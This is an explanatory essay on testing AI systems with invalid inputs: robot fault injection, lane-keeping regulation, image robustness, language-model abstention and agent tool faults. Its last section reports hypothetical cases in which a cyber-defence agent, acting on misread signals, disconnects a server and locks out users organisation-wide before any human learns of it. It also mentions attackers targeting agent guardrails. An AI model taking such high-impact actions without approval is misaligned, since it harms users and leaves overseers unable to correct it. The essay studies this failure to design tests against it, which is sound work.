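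This system would pass a test for crashes and a test for bounded outputs, because "no sign" is a permitted answer and usually the right one. It would fail only if the test required it to flag the frozen image.

It could have been safer for the detector's program to crash, because the controller would then have received no messages and could have told the crew that the alert was unavailable. The crew would still have had no automatic warning, but they would have known to watch for signs themselves. The paper's safety assessment makes the same distinction, since the hazard it assesses is losing the alert without the crew knowing. It rates the severity as minor because pilots are supposed to look for the signs anyway.

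The paper's figures also give a time limit for detecting the freeze. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect the sign from as far as 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres if the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. This leaves 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. If the camera freezes 85 metres from the sign, the crew must therefore receive a message within 1.2 seconds to be able to stop before the sign.

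A program crash is worse than a plausible value if nothing can take over. A car whose only steering program stops in a bend may leave the road immediately, whereas a slightly wrong steering angle might keep it in its lane until the driver reacts.

### EAST: first prove that the fault happened

A test can also pass because the fault never reached its target. If pre-processing removes an injected black image before the network receives it, a normal output does not show how the network handles black images. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Embodied AI Safety Testing, a framework that injects faults into simulated robots and checks whether they reached their target. The framework assigns each run one of six outcomes and uses "invalid" to describe the test rather than the input.

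| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure error | A failure outside the robot's software prevents any conclusion |
| Invalid test | The records don't prove that the fault took effect, or the evidence for judging safety is incomplete |
| Valid, no trigger | The fault took effect, but the robot never reached the situation under test |
| Valid, non-safety failure | The robot failed its task without violating a safety requirement |
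| Valid, defended | The robot met the dangerous situation and handled it safely |
| Valid, safety failure | The robot met the dangerous situation and violated a safety requirement |

The "no trigger" outcome covers cases such as a run that ends before one arm hands an object to the other, if the fault was meant to occur during that handover.

The researchers tested two learned models, ACT and RDT, on six tasks, such as opening a microwave or passing a block between two arms. Both models receive camera images and joint positions, and RDT also receives a written instruction. EAST can introduce eight kinds of fault. It can hide an object in the camera image, delete part of the instruction or swap the objects in it, move an object, change its friction, override the gripper, delay an arm's movements, or alter the timing of a handover. Not every fault suits every model and task, which leaves 74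 combinations of fault, model and task.

In the first experiment, the researchers ran 1,600 tests, 200 for each kind of fault, and every fault took effect. The robot met the dangerous situation in 1,230 tests, violating a safety requirement in 699 of them and coping safely in 531. In the other 370, it never faced that situation and failed its task without violating a safety requirement. A tester who looked only for violations would have counted these 370 tests as passes.

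In another experiment, which compared ways of choosing tests, EAST made 600 attempts and produced 515 valid tests. The other 85 attempts either failed the checks before execution or left no reliable evidence. Of the valid tests, 182 ended in a safety failure. The robot still completed its task in 82 of these, so a check on task completion alone would have missed 45% of the safety failures. In one run, the researchers changed the instruction from putting a container on a plate to putting the plate on the container. The robot released the container too far from the plate's centre and later completed the original task. Any horizontal error of more than 5 centimetres counted as a violation, so the number of safety failures depends partly on how strict the rules are.

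EAST generated tests for all 74 combinations in each of five repetitions, while random selection from permitted tests covered 59 to 63. But random selection found 39 distinct patterns of safety failure, and EAST found 27.

The results are weaker evidence about what caused the failures. In the first experiment, five very different faults, from a deleted phrase to a change in friction, each led to safety failures in 33.5% or 34% of runs, so some combinations of task and model may be unsafe whatever the fault. The 600 fault-free runs in the comparison had no safety failures, but this may not show that the faults caused the failures, because EAST's definition of a safety failure requires the robot to meet an injected danger. Altering the handover caused a violation in all 200 runs, perhaps because releasing an object too early is itself unsafe, whatever the model does next. All the tests used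 simulated robots, and Tian and colleagues leave tests on physical ones for later work.

### What a lane-keeping car must do

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains requirements that a tester can check without knowing the correct steering angle. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed at up to 130 kilometres per hour on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separated from oncoming traffic. The system may operate only under certain conditions, which act as its ODD and include suitable weather, an available driver and no failure that affects safety.

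If a condition no longer holds, the system must normally issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, at once. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For fog, roadworks or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The sequence is then:

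- The system keeps driving. It may slow down but may not stop unless the situation requires it.
- Within 4 seconds, it must make the warning stronger.
- If the driver doesn't respond, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. A severe failure permits an immediate start.
- During the manoeuvre, it turns on the hazard lights and brings the car to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

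At a constant 130 kilometres per hour, the car travels 361 metres in the first ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop. The transition demand must therefore begin at least 524 metres before an exit, unless the car slows down earlier.

The regulation addresses some of the unsafe cases in the table of responses. The system must monitor whether the driver is available and stop the car if the driver doesn't take over. It must choose the lowest-risk stopping place it can reach, and it may drive faster than 60 kilometres per hour only if it can change lanes while stopping. It should avoid starting an ordinary lane change if it can predict a transition demand before the lane change ends, but this doesn't cover unforeseen demands, such as when fog appears halfway through.

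The ten seconds of continued driving are a strong reason to test a model outside its domain. A car that enters fog may have to steer through it for more than 300 metres while it waits for the driver. Under the regulation, a single sensor failure also isn't severe unless something else makes operation unsafe, so the car may not stop immediately just because a camera has frozen. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, a robot's movements went wrong within three seconds of its camera freezing. A car that depended on one camera in this way couldn't drive safely for ten seconds, so it would need other sensors to keep it in its lane.

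For fog, the response time under the regulation starts when the system detects the fog. A system that takes 20 seconds to detect it and then immediately issues a takeover demand meets that rule, although it may break the separate requirement to recognise every situation in which the driver must take over. Testers should therefore measure response time from the moment they inject the fault.

These figures come from the 01 series of amendments, which took effect in January 2023. Supplement 4, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, later changed the wording on engine restarts and restricted some lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists proposals for a sixth supplement, so details may change again. A separate regulation for fully driverless systems followed on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous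 vehicles* (2026). The new regulation requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

### A one-page test record

A test with an invalid input needs a record that another engineer can check. The tester fills in every field except the proof and the result before the run, so nobody can adjust the expected response to match what happened. EAST also saves the fault, the random seeds and the software versions in advance.

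The table shows two invented examples. The first passes. The second is an invalid test because the log doesn't prove that the frozen image reached the network. The crew's message appeared in time, but something else may have caused it, so the tester has to repair the logging and repeat the run.

| Field | Altitude too high | Frozen camera |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Altitude above 15,000 feet | Repeated image with fresh time stamps |
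| Layer that must respond | The subsystem around the take-off constituent | The constituent that contains the sign detector |
| Injected input | 20,000 feet in every message for 5 seconds during take-off | An image of an empty taxiway, repeated from 85 metres before the sign |
| Proof that the fault reached its target | The log at the guard's input shows 20,000 feet in all 100 messages | The log at the network's input is missing |
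| Expected response | An alarm; the conventional program supplies the setting; nothing uses the model's output | A message to the crew that the alert is unavailable |
| Time limit, from injection | 0.1 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Result | Pass: alarm and switch after 0.06 seconds | Invalid test: message after 0.9 seconds, but no proof of the fault |

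## Can invalid classes be written for images, text and agents?

Testers can name invalid classes for images and text, choose examples and write down the expected response in advance. But a photograph or a question to a chatbot has no simple valid range, unlike altitude or Mach number, and for many classes a person has to decide whether an input belongs, and sometimes whether the response was good enough. The replies an AI agent gets from its tools are an easier case, because engineers can describe their format in a schema.

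### Attributes and severity levels

A tester can describe images by attributes, such as blur, and divide each attribute into levels of severity. This is more practical than defining "too blurred" by listing pixel values. The table shows such levels for the detector of "no entry" signs, with invented limits.

| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD, but people can read the sign | People can't read the sign |
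|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Edges spread over at most 2 pixels | 3 to 8 pixels | More than 8 pixels |
| Brightness | Daylight | Dusk without taxiway lights | A black or fully white image |
| Occlusion | Up to 20% of the sign hidden | 20% to 60% hidden | More than 60% hidden |
| Weather | Dry or light rain | Moderate snow | Snow that covers the sign |

If people can still read the sign, the tester can measure the network's accuracy and check whether the guard raised a fault. Otherwise, the test can only check how the system responds. A sign can also become unreadable while conditions are still within the ODD. An ODD that covers all weather, like that of Sahu and Carlan's stop-sign detector, includes snow so heavy that no camera could show the sign. In that case, engineers have to narrow the ODD or add another source of information, such as a map.

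Problems also occur together, as when a dirty lens meets low sun. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, present a tool that estimates how a network performs under such combinations. The tester chooses several perturbations, each with levels from 0 (none) to 5. A configuration σ sets one level for each, so (2, 4, 2) could mean contrast at level 2, scale at 4 and blur at 2. The robustness score of a configuration is

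r_σ = (inputs classified correctly under σ) / (all inputs tested).

Three perturbations with six levels each, including no change, give 216 configurations. One changes nothing, 15 apply a single perturbation, 75 apply two and 125 apply all three. The tool runs the 91 configurations with at most two perturbations and trains a random forest on the results to predict the other 125. The random forest can learn from the pairs how perturbations interact, for instance that blur does more harm at low contrast. If perturbations acted independently, the tester could multiply their individual scores instead, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give 0.504 for all three.

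Arif and colleagues tried this on five networks, four for images and one that decides whether two questions mean the same. More than 90% of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the measured ones, and the tool needed 58% to 83% fewer runs of the network. They summarise the error over groups of configurations as less than 7%, but it reached 10.9 percentage points in the group that matters most to a tester of abnormal inputs, where all three perturbations were at level 3 or above. Like pairwise testing, the method can miss a failure that appears only when three problems coincide. Adding a few three-way tests improved the predictions.

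### How often each condition occurs

TestifAI gives every configuration equal weight, so 58% of the total comes from images with all three problems. The average therefore isn't the network's accuracy in service, where most images may be clear.

A tester can weight the results by the class probabilities from Wiesbrock's model of an ODD. The classes come from an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties. If 3/7 of the animals in a set of photographs are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the class "black dog" has a probability of 1/7.

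Properties often depend on each other. High-speed railway lines, for example, have gentler curves than urban ones. A table of all joint probabilities would soon become unmanageable, so engineers enter only the overall frequency of each value and a simple rule for the dependence, and an algorithm computes the joint probabilities. Wiesbrock builds a model of tracks, signals, road crossings and weather this way and draws random scenes from it.

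The same weights can correct the results of tests that engineers have already run. Suppose a network is right on 98% of 500 clear images and 80% of 500 foggy ones, which gives 89% overall. If fog occurs 5% of the time, the estimated accuracy in service is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80% = 97.1%. Weighting cannot provide an estimate for snow if the test set has no snow images.

Wiesbrock cites earlier experiments on a simple example, in which choosing tests by even rough frequencies gave better results than choosing them combinatorially. The railway example only shows that engineers can build such a model. It includes no results for a trained network, and Wiesbrock names testing a concrete AI system as the next step.

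### Where valid images end

Arif and colleagues leave the choice of perturbations to experts, but they suggest using Kernel Inception Distance (KID) to judge whether a configuration still produces valid images. KID measures how far a set of altered images has moved from the originals, using the internal activity of a trained image network. On inspection, the driving scenes generally seemed valid up to a KID of about 0.06. Configuration (1, 1, 3, 5) scored 0.044 and looked valid, while (1, 4, 5, 0) scored 0.088 and probably wasn't. The severity levels in each configuration add up to 10, so a limit on their total wouldn't have separated the two.

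KID compares sets of images, so every image in a configuration shares one score. In another of the five tasks, which used small photographs, some images with the same score were recognisable and others weren't. A tester can use the score to choose which configurations a person should inspect, but not to determine whether a particular image is valid.

People can settle more of these cases. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels. This test differs from the specification's, which may exclude a clear picture because it was taken at night.

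Suppose 50 people try to name signs shown at six levels of blur, from 0 to 5, and 50, 49, 46, 40, 22 and 3 of them are right at the respective levels. If the tester requires 90% to be right, images are valid up to level 2. If 75% is enough, they are valid up to level 3. The data don't determine which share to require, so the tester has to choose one and record it before testing the network. At level 4, where people are divided, a wrong answer could come from a flaw in the network or from the blur, so these images are better suited to testing the guard than to measuring accuracy.

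Researchers also disagree about whether unrealistic images are valid tests. Riccio and Tonella distinguish realism from validity, since an edited photograph of a dog can look artificial and still show a dog. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) calls cartoon-like images "arguably not valid" as tests, even if people can identify the object. Requiring realism makes sense when the tests must support a claim about failures on real roads. A recognisable object is probably enough when the aim is to find weaknesses for engineers to investigate.

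### Generated images that show nothing

Test generators often produce invalid images by accident. They search for an image that the network under test gets wrong by changing the pixels of an existing image, altering the compressed description that a generative network turns into an image, or moving the control points of a drawn digit. The image they find may show nothing recognisable. If developers spend five minutes on each of 1,000 such failures and 42% of the images are meaningless, they waste 35 hours.

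That percentage comes from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023), which studied three generators and eight networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers. A separate model, trained on the same data as the networks, checked whether each generated image resembled that data. It rejected 42% of the images on average and between 73% and 100% in the worst cases.

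The invalid images also made the tests look more thorough. Many testers measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that their tests activate. For one small digit network, the valid images from the generator DeepXplore activated 38.5% of the units and the invalid ones 55.8%. Across all networks, generators and kinds of coverage, invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. One generator, DeepConcolic, inflated this figure because it accounted for a third of the comparisons and produced no valid images. Without it, the share in Dola's tables is below 60%, which is still high enough to give testers who aim for coverage a reason to keep meaningless images.

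The number of images judged invalid depends heavily on which model judges them. Dola repeated the analysis with a second judging model. For one digit network, the first model rejected fewer than 1% of the images from the generator DLFuzz, and the second rejected all of them. Both models had separated real digits from pictures of clothing with error rates below 2%, but success at that easy task was no evidence that they could judge a slightly damaged digit.

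Riccio and Tonella compared five generators on three tasks, using two automatic validators and 220 people. The validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time, but had more trouble with complex images. If people accept most images, 78% agreement is weaker evidence for the validators than it seems, because a validator that accepts everything would also agree with people most of the time. The 84% also depends on a setting, because one validator lets the tester choose what share of ordinary images to reject.

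An image can also be valid and have the wrong label. If a generator distorts a 4 until people read it as a 9, a network that answers "9" is right, but the test records a failure because the label is still 4.

These studies are several years old, but later work still relies on people to check the images. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists similarity scores and manual inspection as the ways to check validity. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) improved a generator by keeping its images closer to the average of what it had learned. Two assessors accepted 11 of 25 generated digits (44%) without this change and 80% at the best setting. With 25 images, the true acceptance rate for the unchanged generator could be from about 25% to 65%.

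### Invalid classes for language models

The table proposes classes for a veterinary clinic's chat service. The question about a dose comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), and the other examples are invented.

| Class | Example | Expected response | Can a simple program recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or truncated text | "How much should I give my" | Ask for the rest | Empty text, yes; truncated text, sometimes |
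| Broken encoding | "Â½ tablet" where the owner typed "½ tablet" | Ask the owner to confirm the amount | Common patterns only |
| Outside the service's scope | "Fill in my tax return" | Decline and explain what the service covers | Clear cases only |
| Missing premise | The dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram; how much should the dog get? | Ask for the dog's weight | Only for expected kinds of question |
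| False premise | "Since chocolate is safe for dogs, how much can mine have?" | Correct the claim and give no amount | No, it takes knowledge of the subject |
| Contradictory instructions | "Answer in one word and explain every step" | Point out the conflict or follow a written priority | Rarely |

Broken encoding can change a value in a text and leave it looking plausible, like an altitude with a missing zero. If a faulty program drops the character "½", "1½ tablets" becomes "1 tablets", which looks like a small typing error but cuts the dose by a third. A check for strange characters finds nothing, so the tester has to introduce the fault in the text-conversion code.

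Whether a premise is missing depends on the whole conversation. The question about the dose is valid if the owner gave the weight two messages earlier, so a tester has to store the conversation as part of the input.

These classes don't form a partition, because a message can be truncated and also contain a false premise. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise describe their six categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. A tester can record a yes or no for each of the six properties, which gives up to 64 combinations that don't overlap. Alternatively, the specification can state which problem the service must deal with first.

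### Questions without an answer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. The questions covered false premises, missing details, unknown answers, outdated information, matters of opinion and unclear intentions. A model passed if it abstained, for example by saying it didn't know or pointing out what was wrong with the question.

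For mathematics and science, the researchers took answerable problems and deleted everything before the final question. The two versions differ in one respect, much like a test that breaks a single rule. The model should answer the full version and abstain on the shortened one, so a model that refuses everything will fail on the full version.

Results were nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers, but models almost never abstained on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed about equally well. Further training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in two models, and a larger reasoning budget generally made abstention worse. A carefully written system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model) increased abstention. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures don't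 measure the models of October 2026. The paired questions are still a good way to test newer models.

Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labelled. The definition of abstention was also broad, since a response with caveats could count. For a single service, the tester can write a stricter rule, such as requiring the response to the dose question to ask for the weight and not to contain an amount. A program can check most of this rule. A rule such as "corrects the false claim politely and clearly" still needs a person to check it, or a judging model whose errors the tester has measured.

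The models' reasoning sometimes expressed doubt before they gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that the internal state of reasoning models reflects whether a problem is solvable, even when they answer anyway. A guard might be able to use this signal. The test should still judge the final answer, because an owner who reads "100 milligrams" will act on it.

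A single pass is even weaker evidence for a language model than for the take-off model, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same question can get a refusal on one run and a dose on the next. If the tester draws both the questions and the runs at random, 299 passes with no failures again support a failure rate below 1%, but only for the kinds of question in the sample.

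### Faulty tool results

An agent for the clinic might look up the dog's weight, calculate the dose and order the tablets. For a 20-kilogram dog, the correct dose in the example is 100 milligrams.

| Tool result | Example | Possible consequence | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The record contains no weight | The agent assumes a typical weight | Ask the owner and order nothing |
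| Stale | 4 kilograms, from when the dog was a puppy | A dose of 20 milligrams | Reject weights older than a fixed limit |
| Wrong format | "44", in pounds and without a unit | A dose of 220 milligrams | Reject a weight without a unit |
| Error message | "Error 503: service unavailable" | Code that extracts the first number reads 503 kilograms | Retry a fixed number of times, then stop |

Most of the textbook method works for these classes. A schema can require a number, a unit and a date, and the tester can break one requirement at a time. The tester injects the fault by replacing the clinic's database with a small program that returns the chosen result. They can then check the order log to see whether the agent ordered anything, without having to judge how well it explained the problem.

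The timing of a fault matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent's earlier actions may already have had effects. Suppose the pharmacy accepts an order, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent receives an error message. If the agent retries, the owner may get the tablets twice. The tester should inject the error before the order goes through in one test and after it in another, and count the orders each time.

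### An ODD for agents that defend networks

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt the ODD to agents that respond to cyberattacks. A car's ODD describes its surroundings. Theirs also limits what the agent may do:

ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P.

A is the set of asset types, T the time windows, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the permitted responses. In the example, during supervised normal operation, the agent may isolate a non-production computer that holds internal data. A tester can derive invalid classes from this by changing one element at a time, so that the asset is a customer-facing server, the time is a maintenance window, the data are trade secrets, or the response is an attempt to revoke every password in the organisation.

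The framework also prescribes responses. An agent can be in one of four states: it only advises, takes reversible actions, takes high-impact actions or stops. If information about planned changes to the network is missing or stale, the agent switches from automatic containment to advice. A tester can check this rule without knowing whether an attack is under way.

Some limits on an agent depend on context. For example, an agent may temporarily gain permission to isolate a production server if there are strong signs of ransomware and a fresh attestation (recent proof that a system is in a trusted state). The tester therefore needs two tests with the same signs of attack, one with a fresh attestation and the other with an expired attestation.

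Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two hypothetical failures. In the first, an agent sees a server renaming files in bulk, mistakes this for ransomware and disconnects the server. The cause is actually an approved migration that was missing from the declared ODD. In the second, clocks drift after maintenance and many one-time login codes fail. The agent mistakes this for an attack and locks out legitimate users across the organisation, and a person learns of it only afterwards. Their remedies include requiring two independent signs of ransomware and approval by two people before any high-impact action on accounts.

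This analytic evaluation checks the scenarios against the paper's own criteria. The paper describes the resulting passes and fails as illustrative, not as measurements from a working security centre. The framework does define quantities that an operator could measure in practice drills, such as the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within a time limit.

The fallback to advice also needs testing against an attacker. Kang and colleagues warn that attackers may target the agent's logs and guardrails. An attacker who interrupts the feed of planned changes could stop the agent from containing attacks automatically, and the test for missing information would still pass.
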